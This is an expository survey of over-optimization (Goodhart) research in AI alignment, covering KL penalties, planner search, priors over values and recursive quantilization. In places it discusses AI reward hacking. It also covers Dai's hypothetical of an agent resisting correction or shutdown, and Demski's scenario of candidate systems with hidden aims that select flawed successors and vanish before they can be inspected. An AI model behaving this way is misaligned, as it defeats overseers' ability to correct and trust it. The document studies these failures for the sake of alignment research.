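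A related experiment of theirs casts doubt on whether closeness to the original reference is what matters. They kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the agent's current policy, so the agent could drift any distance from the original in stages. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty did not achieve the same result.

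### Longer and harder search

Most of these experiments stop at a fixed amount of optimization, but *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also tests what happens with more. Its method uses the reference differently, by having a person compare what the optimized agent did with what the reference did. A program then learns from these comparisons to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. In versions of the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato settings with weaker references, the repaired proxy did better than the best distance limits that Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then optimized the repaired proxies for longer than during the repair, performance held or improved in traffic and the pandemic but eventually deteriorated in diabetes care. The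 experiments simulated the comparisons using the true reward, so the results do not include a real person's mistakes.

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) directly varied the strength of the search on simulated robots. Their planner starts from a policy cloned from recorded behaviour. At each step, it makes 256 random variations on that policy's plan and scores them with a model trained on human or simulated comparisons. It then blends the variations into one plan, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carries out the first action and starts again. One setting, the temperature, controls how much more weight the higher-scoring variations get.

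They prove that the true gain from favouring some plans can differ from the apparent gain by at most

σ · √χ²

where σ is the spread of the scorer's errors across the planner's own variations. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans makes √χ² about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 256 looks about 2.8 standard deviations better than average, so errors with only a fifth of the spread of the scores are enough, in the worst case, to cancel the whole gain. The best rule against the worst case is a chi-squared penalty that becomes heavier as σ grows, and once σ reaches the spread of the scores themselves the planner should not search at all.

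The table gives the true return under hard search. The figures in brackets show how often the robot finished the task.

| Planner | Running robot, crowd labels | Opening a drawer, simulated labels | Opening a drawer, human labels | Sliding a plate, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1,111 (10 of 10) |
| Search with a perfect scorer | 980 | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,090 (10 of 10) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |
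| Search with a learned scorer | 262 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 480 (5 of 10) | 211 (0 of 10) | 448 (7 of 10) |
| Several scorers, minus their disagreement | 295 | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |
| Worst-case rule, calibrated on 100 pairs | 357 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |

Most of the safeguards failed somewhere. Chi-squared weights at the same temperature helped with the running robot but not with the drawer. Subtracting the scorers' disagreement worked when the planner reached places that the scorers overrated to different degrees, and failed when the scorers all shared the same error.

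The human labels did worst, although they agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller decided, and the resulting scorer was 97% accurate on pairs held back for testing. The labeller had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to judge. A planner mostly chooses among nearly equal plans, so it most needed labels for pairs like these. Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect this problem. One scorer for the drawer was 88% accurate on held-back pairs, but its ranking of the planner's own variations had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking.

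The calibrated rule avoids the problem by measuring the scorer where the planner will use it. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own variations, and the share that the scorer orders the same way determines how hard the planner may search. In the table, the ranking comes from the true return. The rule held in every robot-arm task shown, but with the human-labelled scorer it did so by allowing no search. It also missed gains on a window-opening task where unrestrained search helped. Using half of the labels on the planner's own attempts did more to make hard search useful, raising the return on the drawer task from 504 to 834.

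Bakshi and Bose then replaced the true ranking with their own judgement. When the person whose labels had trained the scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's ranking, it barely searched and succeeded every time. Correcting for the many pairs that both people called ties brought the first person's result back to 10 out of 10. However, this kind of correction cannot reveal a mistake that the scorer shares with the person checking it.

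## Can the warning be built into the agent's prior over values?

A penalty restrains an agent that still treats V as its true goal. Designers could instead tell the agent that all-out pursuit of a proxy tends to end badly, and let it work out how hard to optimize. Its caution would then follow from its own estimate of U, so it would gain nothing by getting around it. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong tested how much this would achieve if the agent knew only that over-optimization happens.

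### One inequality

Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an error:

U = V + W

The agent knows the proxy V and has a prior over its possible errors W. Suppose the prior is symmetric, so each W is as likely as −W. In the nail factory, W is the number of true nails minus the number of pieces of metal. The agent then thinks it equally likely that the owner wants nails (V + W) and that the owner wants twice the metal minus the nails (V − W). The errors cancel, so the agent maximizes V, even though its prior allows for every kind of mistake in the proxy.

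The warning is that the default policy π₀, such as running the factory as before, beats the maximizing policy π_V:

U(π₀) > U(π_V)

Substituting V + W for U and rearranging gives

W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀)

The right-hand side, which Armstrong calls C, is never negative, because π_V by definition scores highest on V. So whenever an error W passes this test, −W fails it. The test keeps the objective that rewards nails and removes the one that rewards metal at the expense of nails. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so their average, W′, is generally far from zero, and the agent now maximizes V + W′.

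Armstrong found this hopeful. A more powerful agent can push V higher, which makes C larger and the test stricter, so the most powerful agents learn the most from the warning. A weaker agent might get the same benefit by calculating C for an imaginary maximizer for which everything goes unexpectedly well.

### Just below the maximum

The warning covers only two policies, but an agent usually has many more. Suppose there are three. The default scores 0 on V, the maximizer scores 10, and a near-maximizer scores 9.9. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

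| Policy | V | Expected U before the warning | Expected U after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Near-maximizer | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The warning requires the default's error to exceed the maximizer's by more than 10. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 14.1, so the probability of this under the prior is 24%. When the difference does exceed 10, it averages 18.3. The two errors contribute equally to it, so the default's expected error rises to 9.2 and the maximizer's falls to −9.2. The near-maximizer's error is independent of both, so its expected value stays at zero.

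The agent therefore drops the maximizer and picks the near-maximizer, although the designers would surely have wanted the warning to cover both. If the maximizer melts down the world's railways to make metal rods, the near-maximizer might melt down its ships. A commenter under *All I know is Goodhart* predicted this. If W can be any function at all, learning that one policy is bad gives almost no information about another, so the agent will find a different extreme policy that the warning doesn't cover. Armstrong replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". In the example, the warning carries about two bits, because it rules out roughly three-quarters of what the prior allowed.

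The commenter suggested extending the warning to every policy that does "too well" on V. If the agent also believes that the default beats the near-maximizer, its estimate for the default rises to about 13.3, and it does nothing new. With smaller errors, with a standard deviation of 1, its estimate for the default is about 6.8, and the agent chooses a policy that scores 9, just below the cutoff for "too well". The commenter suspected that the extended warning might be a complicated way to specify a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough score. In both cases, somebody has to decide how well is too well, which is the same problem as in the x + 2y example at the start.

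### Which policies are alike?

The near-maximizer escapes because its error is independent of the maximizer's. For two extreme policies this is hard to believe, since whatever ruins one will often ruin the other. In the example, the expected true value of any policy after the warning is

V + 9.2 × (r₀ − r_V)

where r₀ is the correlation of its error with the default's error and r_V is the correlation with the maximizer's.

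| Policy | V | r₀ | r_V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-maximizer, unrelated to the others | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Near-maximizer, slightly like the maximizer | 9.9 | 0 | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| Near-maximizer, fairly like the maximizer | 9.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Default | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Improved version of the default | 5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11.4 |

A correlation of just over 0.08 is enough for the default to beat the near-maximizer. If the agent can also improve on the default without changing it much, it prefers that to both. Designers hope for this behaviour, and the warning produces it with very little knowledge of how errors are related.

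But the formula now rewards resemblance to trusted behaviour and penalizes resemblance to extreme behaviour. The correlations serve the same purpose as the distance from a baseline in an impact penalty, and somebody has to supply them. The agent will do best with an extreme policy that the prior wrongly treats as uncorrelated with the maximizer.

Greater power can also make this harder. Suppose the maximizer's score rises to 100, the near-maximizer's rises to 99, and the errors keep their standard deviation of 10. The agent then rates the default at 51 and the maximizer at 49, and it picks the near-maximizer unless the correlation is above 0.94. The test is stricter, as Armstrong expected, but it is strict about one policy. (If the errors grow in proportion to the scores, the threshold stays at 0.08.)

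Marklund and colleagues give some idea of how much the designers would have to specify. They prove a lower bound on the information that a fixed proxy must contain about U if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(s ‖ b)

Here s is the lowest true value the designers would accept, and b is roughly what they would get from an agent maximizing an arbitrary objective. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The number p is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. Because any given outcome is probably out of reach, the proxy must identify about 1/p safe ones for one of them to be achievable. If s is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, compared with the two bits in Armstrong's warning.

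The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the agent already knows how outcomes divide into groups of equal value. In this version, p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. If the agent could reach the easiest group half the time, the 4 million bits would shrink to 8. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the reduction would be nearly this large, since similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The theorem also takes the grouping as given and leaves out the information needed to draw it up, which Armstrong's agent lacks.

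### A mixture of wrong objectives

A designer could respond by giving the agent a much richer prior that assigns careful probabilities to many candidate objectives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on something like this for its proposed "Scientist AI", which would stay appropriately uncertain about what people intend and therefore act conservatively. According to the paper, this requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning, meaning methods that keep probabilities over many hypotheses and update them on evidence.

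Demski objects to the whole approach in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), asking why a weighted mixture of slightly wrong objectives would be any safer to optimize than a single slightly wrong one. The objection rests on a fact that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted. An agent that maximizes its expected reward over a set of candidate objectives chooses exactly as it would if it maximized their average. The mixture might be closer to U than any one candidate and withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski regards this as a difference of degree.

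The usual answer is that maximizing expected value is the best anyone can do with the information available, which is true if the prior is right. *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, shows how an ideal prior prevents over-optimization. Suppose the options' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. One option scores 10 on the proxy V, but its error has a standard deviation of 10. Another scores 6, with an error of only 2. An agent that knows all this estimates the first option's true value at 2.0 and the second's at 5.2, and picks the second. In the team's own simulations, where the size of the error varied from option to option, the options with the highest proxy scores were worth no more than average, and the agent did much better with options that had modest scores.

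But if the designers wrongly set the first error at 2 instead of 10, the agent estimates that option at 8.6 and picks it. The prior is then a proxy for the ideal prior, and the agent chooses badly wherever the difference between them makes a worse option look best.

Guarantees for Bayesian agents therefore usually require realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. For values, this means that some candidate objective has to match what people want. This assumption can easily fail, as in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where a robot considers only objectives that are weighted sums of the features it observes. If it saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would match what Alice wants, and no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the right answer. Demski points out that without realizability, an agent's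 beliefs may never settle, because each new piece of evidence can favour a different wrong hypothesis.

Demski suggests calibration, which doesn't require the true values to be among the agent's hypotheses. A calibrated agent checks its estimates against results and corrects any systematic bias. If options it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it marks them down and starts to prefer options rated 0.989. This helps with errors the agent has met many times, but not much with extreme options, which it has rarely or never tried. The agent also needs some way to observe how good the results really were.

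### The hypothesis that loses the vote

Even if the truth is on the list, the agent may sacrifice it. Suppose that every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, that the true one has weight w, and that some plan earns a full 1 from it. The agent will never choose a plan whose average score is below w, since that plan is always available. A plan worth u on the true objective has an average of at most wu + (1 − w), so

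u ≥ (2w − 1) / w

| Weight on the true objective | Least the agent can deliver on it |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0 |
| 60% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.89 |

This is the worst case that Demski has in mind when he says that a weight below one half guarantees nothing. The weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis against another, not the share of the world that each receives. For example, an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples has no reason to make some of each. If it has enough metal to make 100 of either, then making all paperclips, all staples or half of each gives the same expected score of 50. An object that served as both would be worth making only if the metal were enough for more than 50 of them.

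Demski grants that the worst case is too pessimistic, because the plausible hypotheses all come from the same evidence about people and should agree about a lot. This agreement can protect against over-optimization. If some plan scores 0.95 under every hypothesis, the agent's chosen plan must average at least 0.95 across them, so it scores at least 0.75 under the true objective even if that objective has a weight of only 20%.

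But this depends on 1 being the highest possible score. Demski expects the hypotheses to agree about familiar plans and to disagree about strange ones, which are far more numerous. Suppose there are five equally weighted hypotheses, and no familiar plan scores above 1 under any of them. A strange plan that scores 5 under four of them and −2 under the fifth, which happens to be true, averages 3.6. It easily beats every familiar plan, even though the agent has taken the true hypothesis into account.

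A commenter replied that the agent would notice the disagreement and ask the people in charge. If a plan is very bad under even one plausible hypothesis, asking is valuable, and the answer would rule out the wrong hypotheses. This is a good reply as long as people can answer. Demski responded that an agent can't spend unlimited resources on asking, and that eventually no available evidence will distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The agent will then optimize whatever mixture is left.

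Designers can also combine the hypotheses without averaging them. In the lava experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot judge each route by whichever plausible objective scored it lowest. Without that step, the robot's uncertainty about lava would have had no effect. The commenter noted that under such a rule the true objective need not be on the list, as long as every plan it rules out is also ruled out by at least one hypothesis on the list. That is a much weaker requirement than realizability, though a plan that nobody foresaw could still pass.

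Worst-case planning has its own difficulties. The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, including, in the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, a giant pot of gold. The result also depends on where each objective has its zero. Suppose there are two routes and two objectives, A and B:

| Route | Score under A | Score under B | Worst case | Worst case, measured from route 2 |
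|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The robot takes route 1 when the routes are scored from one reference point and route 2 when they are scored from the other, although each objective still ranks the routes as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Measuring from the robot's starting position makes it stay put when it is very uncertain. Measuring from typical behaviour in the training environment worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. So the designer has to choose a baseline, as with an impact penalty.

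Demski's alternative to averaging is to multiply a plan's scores under the different hypotheses, each raised to the power of that hypothesis's weight, so that no gain elsewhere could justify reducing one score to zero. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 20%. Plan A scores 0.8 under every hypothesis, while plan B scores 0.1 under the true objective and 1 under all the others. Plan B has the higher average (0.82 against 0.80), but plan A has the higher product (0.80 against 0.63). Adding 10 points to every score changes no hypothesis's preferences, yet it gives plan B the higher product. Demski offered the product only to show that alternatives to averaging exist, and expected it to have problems of its own.

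### What Armstrong's replies settle

Armstrong agreed in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that realizability is necessary, and gave three replies.

The most ambitious approach is to construct the set of hypotheses so that it must contain the truth. In Armstrong's research, a person's values are whatever a specified process produces from observations of that person, together with some explicit assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. If the set contains everything the process could produce, it contains the right answer by definition. This settles realizability in the technical sense, so the guarantees that depend on it become available. Whether the process produces what people really want now depends on the assumptions. Demski also doubted that people have an exact objective for any process to find, and thought that methods which don't assume one would be more robust, but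 admitted to not having fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

Armstrong also argued that the prior doesn't have to anticipate every future problem. People's preferences about their own values are conditional, so the designers need only define something that will recognize a problem when it comes up. But an agent that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find plans whose problems the recognizer misses, for the same reason that it finds loopholes in any other rule.

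The remaining reply, about sacrificed hypotheses, seems to me the most useful of the three. Demski's worst case assumes that value is roughly proportional to resources, but Armstrong thinks human values are fragile, meaning that losing any one key ingredient would be a steep loss. An agent that knows this will try to keep a reasonable amount of everything. Diminishing returns alone change the paperclip example. If the value of a pile of paperclips or staples is the square root of the number, making 100 of one kind has an expected score of 5, and making 50 of each has an expected score of 7.1.

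In Armstrong's fuller version, the true objective behaves like a softened minimum of several features, so the scarcest one matters most. The agent doesn't know which features count, so it protects all the candidates, with different weights. In the content recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, this would stop the agent from giving up diversity and community well-being for revenue, if both were on its list of features. It would not help in the x + 2y example, because nobody knew that y mattered. The claim that value is fragile describes the shape of U, and it is useful only if the agent also has a long enough list of features.

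Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's robot-and-baby proposal, argued that an agent with permanently vague values would waste an enormous amount on things that people might value but in fact don't. For example, if only three features matter and the agent divides its resources equally among a list of twelve, the three get a quarter of what they could have had. With square-root returns, only half the value is lost, and if returns diminish faster, the loss is smaller still. Armstrong accepts the loss because diminishing returns limit it, and because the alternative is to maximize a wrong objective with no vagueness. In *When Goodharting is optimal* he argues that people fear over-optimization because they know things about U that they have not managed to tell the agent, such as that returns diminish.

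Dai also worried that the agent would resist correction. If people worked out their values more precisely, they would want to shut the agent down or change its objective, so the agent would have a reason to hinder them. Dai concluded that the agent's safety would depend mostly on whatever kept it open to correction. Armstrong did not dispute this directly, and described the approach as a way to avoid disaster while other work tried to identify people's actual values.

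### A prior about the prior

Armstrong's proposal in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* has four steps. The designers write down their best guess at U, then estimate how far wrong it might be. The agent infers from people's later behaviour how well they judged their own uncertainty, and corrects the estimate. The process then repeats for other kinds of uncertainty.

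Dai asked how the third step could work. In Dai's example, the designers are certain that a computation has no value when it is in fact terrible. If the agent starts with the same certainty, it gives the correct view zero probability, and ordinary updating can't raise that, whatever people do. Had it started with even one chance in a million, six pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the computation is terrible, would bring it to even odds. So does the agent need a further prior about how far to trust the one it was given?

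Building the warning into the prior seems to require an assumption about how people make mistakes, and that assumption can be wrong too. In Armstrong's example, people first estimate that one unknown object in twelve matters to them, then one in nine, then one in six, while the truth is one in three. An agent that sees these upward revisions should expect another, but the three estimates don't determine how large it will be. The denominators fall by three each time, which suggests that the next estimate will be one in three. The second increase is twice the first, and another doubling would give about 28%. The latest estimate could also be correct. The agent can choose among these possibilities only by relying on such an assumption.

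Armstrong answered that this part was "aspirational", and that the proposal's main point was that over-optimization can be defeated in some circumstances. The proposal says that the agent would need some maximal model with room for all human uncertainty, but that there may be uncertainty no such model includes.

*AISC team report* describes how over-optimization returns at a second level when the agent maximizes expected value under an estimated prior, because the estimated prior becomes the proxy. A distribution over priors would move the problem to a third level. The team's intuition is that more levels don't help, because the first prior was supposed to contain everything the agent knew, and another level could improve on it only if the agent had computed it poorly. But designers often do a poor job, so another level can help when it adds evidence the first prior left out. The estimate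 of one in six, for example, leaves out the record of people's past underestimates.

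## Can a hierarchy of rules settle instead of going on for ever?

If each prior over values needs another prior to correct it, designers could try to build the whole series at once and see whether it settles. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) suggests a way to do this with a hierarchy of attempts to tell a machine what people want.

At the lowest level, the designers write the values down, but whatever they write is a proxy that a strong optimizer will ruin. At the next level, the agent learns the values from people. The designers still have to specify how it learns, and a mistake there can give it a reason to manipulate those people. Behaviour also doesn't reveal values by itself, since the same actions fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. So the designers add a third level, where the agent learns how to learn the values. For example, people might watch others trying to do things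 and label which values were at work. Someone then has to specify how the agent should learn from the labels.

Demski thinks each step up the hierarchy gains something but leaves a new specification problem. The gain comes from feedback that people can't give at lower levels. Rewarding good results won't stop an agent from manipulating whoever hands out the rewards, but people can point to examples of manipulative reasoning and reject them.

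Demski models this kind of learning on how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes when they speak, their corrections are sometimes wrong, and linguists still can't state all the rules of English. Yet children learn to speak correctly, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Demski wants an agent to learn in the same way, treating every kind of feedback as useful but not final. It might learn that someone's judgements are worse just before lunch, and give those judgements less weight. But then the agent has to be able to revise its method for interpreting feedback, and also its method for learning how to interpret feedback.

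### Every level at once

Nobody can train infinitely many levels separately, so Demski proposes a single learner that handles all of them and applies what it learns at one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at every level. The formal version is called recursive quantilization.

In recursive quantilization, the designers don't fix the value function, the reference distribution or the fraction q. They start with a pool of candidate programs, each of which proposes all three, along with an answer to whatever question the designers want answered. The algorithm then runs as follows:

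1. Draw three candidates at random from the pool.
2. Take the value function from one, the reference distribution from another and q from the last.
3. Quantilize with these. Draw new candidates from the reference distribution, rank them by the value function, and pick one at random from the top fraction q.
4. Repeat until there are enough picks to form a new pool, and start again with that pool.
5. Stop when another round leaves the mixture of candidates unchanged, then draw a candidate and use its answer.

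The final pool is a fixed point. It covers every level because the value functions score whole candidates, including any value functions proposed in them. People can therefore reject an answer, a way of scoring answers, or a way of choosing how to score them. Each rejection counts against the starting pools that would have produced what they rejected.

In this version, the way the system interpreted feedback never improved. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, published a few weeks later, allows it to improve. People supply the first reference distribution and the first value function, which interprets their feedback literally. Later rounds use the candidates' own proposals, which may interpret the same feedback with more understanding. If people see the system do something stupid and object, the first round rules out the candidates that do it, and only the remaining candidates can reinterpret the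 objection.

The full process would require far too much computation, so Demski suggests training a less computationally demanding model to imitate each round's pool before starting the next round. This resembles iterated amplification, a proposal by Christiano in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and the next model learns from those answers. A person still makes the decisions at each stage of Christiano's scheme, whereas Demski's process lets the candidates improve on human reasoning, so where it settles matters much more.

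### Does such a process have to settle?

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) studies a regress with the same structure in economics. Suppose a person can take either $100 or a mystery prize, which is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed to make the right choice, but working it out is hard. They could calculate before choosing, but they may not know how long each method of calculation takes, so they could buy a book of algorithms first. Then they would have to decide which book to buy.

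Lipman writes D₀ for the set of actions, D₁ for the set of procedures for choosing among them, D₂ for the larger set that also includes ways of investigating the procedures in D₁, and so on. The regress ends if some set already contains every way of thinking about its own members.

In general, combining D₀, D₁, D₂ and all the rest is not enough to make the hierarchy settle. Consider a procedure that makes one calculation about level 0, then one about level 1, then one about level 2, and never stops. It isn't in any of the numbered sets, because each of them reaches only a finite level. It becomes possible only once all the levels exist, and it brings new uncertainty, so the construction has to continue. Mathematicians can extend a series past all the counting numbers, which they call a transfinite sequence, and Lipman proves that a long enough one always stops adding options.

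The proof needs a cap, which can be infinite, on how much of the uncertainty a single calculation can draw on. Without a cap, the procedures would always outnumber the possibilities used to describe the agent's uncertainty about them, and there would be no fixed point. The ordinary series is enough under limits like those of a real computer. It settles at its first infinite limit if each calculation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and if there is a maximum number of steps.

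So an agent can reason about its own reasoning without contradiction. But the theorem assumes almost nothing about whether the agent's perceptions are accurate, and Lipman notes that they "may be far from correct". Even an agent with terrible judgement has a fixed point. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and at the fixed point no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

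Moral philosophers face a similar regress. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right needs a principle for acting under that uncertainty, and may be unsure about the principle too. This regress can also settle. Suppose that an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and that a person gives equal weight to two ways of rating it. One takes the average, and the other, more cautious, takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case. At level 2, the person applies both methods to the two ratings from level 1, and each later level does the same with the ratings from the level before.

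| Level | Rating by the average | Rating by the cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The ratings close in on 1/3, although the person never becomes certain of either method at any level. Ratings always settle in this way if five conditions hold. There are finitely many methods. Each method gives every act a rating. Small changes in a method's inputs cause only small changes in its outputs. The person gives the methods the same weights at every level. Whenever the ratings from the level below differ, each method's rating falls strictly between the lowest and highest of them. If the methods respond abruptly, or the weights change from level to level, the series may have to continue past the counting numbers, as in Lipman's case.

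### Settling in the wrong place

Suppose the person gives 99% of the weight to the average and 1% to a method that looks only at the worst case. One act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. The alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. At level 1, the average rates the risky act at 0.99, and the worst-case method rates it at 0. At level 2, the weighted average of those ratings is about 0.98. At level n, the weighted average is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.0001 at level 917. The hierarchy therefore settles on the nearly worthless alternative because of the worst-case method, which the person considered 99% likely to be wrong at every level.

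The worst-case method takes over because its rating stays at 0 while the average moves a little closer to 0 at each level. If the person also gives some weight to a method that looks only at the best case, one rating stays at 0 and another at 1 for ever, and the series never settles. This is relevant to over-optimization because designers have used worst-case planning as a safeguard, as in the lava experiment, and even a small weight on it, repeated at every level, can determine the result.

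Recursive quantilization has the same weakness, and Demski expects it to have "lots of crazy fixed points". Demski also warns that one poor input can be enough to spoil a round, because nothing corrects it. A simple model shows how much can depend on the starting pool. Call a candidate sound if the value function and the reference distribution it proposes would both help to select other sound candidates. If a pick is sound only when the value function and reference distribution used to select it both came from sound candidates, a pool with a sound share p produces one with a sound share p². If candidates can make up for one bad input, so that two sound inputs out of three are enough, the new share is 3p² − 2p³.

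| Rounds | Both inputs must be sound | Two of three are enough, starting at 60% | Two of three are enough, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 98% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 28% |
| 4 | 85% | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 53% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 8% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

When both inputs must be sound, a pool that is 100% sound stays that way, but a pool that is 99% sound has almost no sound candidates left after eight rounds. When two out of three are enough, the pool ends up either entirely sound or with no sound candidates, whichever is closer to where it started. Both outcomes are stable, so designers can't tell which one they have reached by checking that the pool has stopped changing.

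Inspecting the final pool may not help either. Demski describes a starting pool mostly of candidates with hidden aims. They choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle flaws that serve those aims, and then they disappear from the pool. By the time people look for the culprits, none are left to reject. People could give feedback on the starting pool directly, but no earlier round selected its members, so the system could not generalize from the feedback to whatever tends to select such candidates. People would have to find every culprit themselves.

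A possible repair is to consider only starting pools that are already fixed points. Anything present at the start would then still be there at the end, and feedback would count against it and against whatever tends to select it. But it is hard to find such a pool without running candidates that might be dangerous. As with Lipman's theorem, the designers can know that fixed points exist without knowing how to find one.

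### Risk that compounds

Repeated quantilizing weakens the c/q bound on the chance of catastrophe. If each round's output becomes the next round's reference distribution, the bound after n rounds is c/qⁿ. The table starts from a reference distribution that produces a catastrophe one time in a million.

| Rounds | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
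| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 3 | no bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 6 | no bound | no bound | 1 in 15,625 |
| 20 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

This is Demski's main reason for doubting that quantilizers are the right starting point. Even if each round discards only the worse half of the options, no guarantee remains after 20 rounds, and the process is supposed to run until it settles.

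Demski suggests that if each round produces better value functions and reference distributions, later rounds can recognize catastrophes that earlier ones could only hedge against. The risk per round might then shrink fast enough to keep the total small. For example, if the first round has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the risk halves each time, the total never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

But the bound gives no reason to expect this. At q = 1%, halving the risk in the second round requires a reference distribution that is catastrophic at most once in two million choices. The first round's output is only guaranteed to be catastrophic at most once in 10,000 choices, so it would have to be 200 times safer than the guarantee. Any argument that it is that safe would have to rely on the quality of the value functions, and the original proof was valuable because it didn't rely on that. Demski could not see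 how to make the argument work.

Catastrophes may not be rare in the reference distribution either, because the choices here are whole reasoning systems. Demski points out that for each system that leads to the values people intended, there may be many equally coherent systems that lead to different values. Suppose one system in a billion in the reference distribution is what the designers want, and ten in a billion pursue some other coherent set of values. The designers need a q of about one in a billion to find the system they want, but c is then at least ten in a billion, so the bound is useless even in the first round.

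In the comments, Demski proposes starting from a system that is fairly good and drawing only small changes to it. The designers would then need catastrophes to be rare only among small changes, a much weaker requirement. But they would also need a definition of "small". Two systems might agree on every question except which value function should come next, and a generation later one of them could have reversed its values. The designers could require that the systems' successors also give similar answers, and so on for later generations, but each added requirement makes suitable changes harder to find.

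Demski also suggests continuing only while each round improves on all the earlier ones in every important respect, including the estimated chance of catastrophe. This at least provides a rule for when to stop. But the estimates come from the earlier systems, so a single bad estimate could ruin every later round.

### Reading the program as a message

In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a different way to collapse the levels. The system assumes from the start that someone is trying to tell it something. It then infers what that person meant, given that they chose the message expecting the system to make this inference.

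Wentworth's example comes from Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue that points to several words on the table. "Blue" could mean sky and sapphire, or it could mean sky and water. Taken literally, the clue makes the two pairs equally likely. But a player who meant sky and water would have said something like "weather", which doesn't suggest sapphire, so "blue" probably means sky and sapphire. Thinking about what the other player thinks could go on for ever, but here it settles after one step, because once both players reason this way, neither has a reason to change.

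For an AI system, the message would include its training data and its own source code, which people wrote because they expected it to lead to a good estimate of their values. If the code contained an error, the system might recognize the error and do something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot treat a reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, and Wentworth's idea extends this to the whole program, including any rule against over-optimization. An agent that read an impact penalty this way might conclude that designers who penalized power did not mean to exempt a helper robot.

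People don't choose their words or their code perfectly, so the system also needs a rough model of what they thought the message would achieve. Demski agreed that a system should treat feedback as an attempt to communicate, and said that recursive quantilization had left this out. But he objected that Wentworth's approach builds in one model of communication, which the system uses to interpret everything, including the code that contains the model. Reading that code as a message might let the system revise the model, but Demski thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and conceded that there was "essentially no theory" to show that a system could do it.

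### Where to stop

Adding levels doesn't produce a final one, because for any collection of levels we can define a new principle that responds to uncertainty about all of them (Tarsney 2019, *Metanormative Regress*). Tarsney concludes that at least one principle must apply to people whatever they believe about it, and proposes a fairly modest one, that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do.

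If something similar holds for machines, part of the agent has to be fixed. Demski wanted to avoid any level that feedback could not reach, but recursive quantilization still has fixed parts. The designers choose the starting pool, and no candidate can replace quantilization with another way of choosing. If quantilizing is the wrong method, the process will never detect the error.

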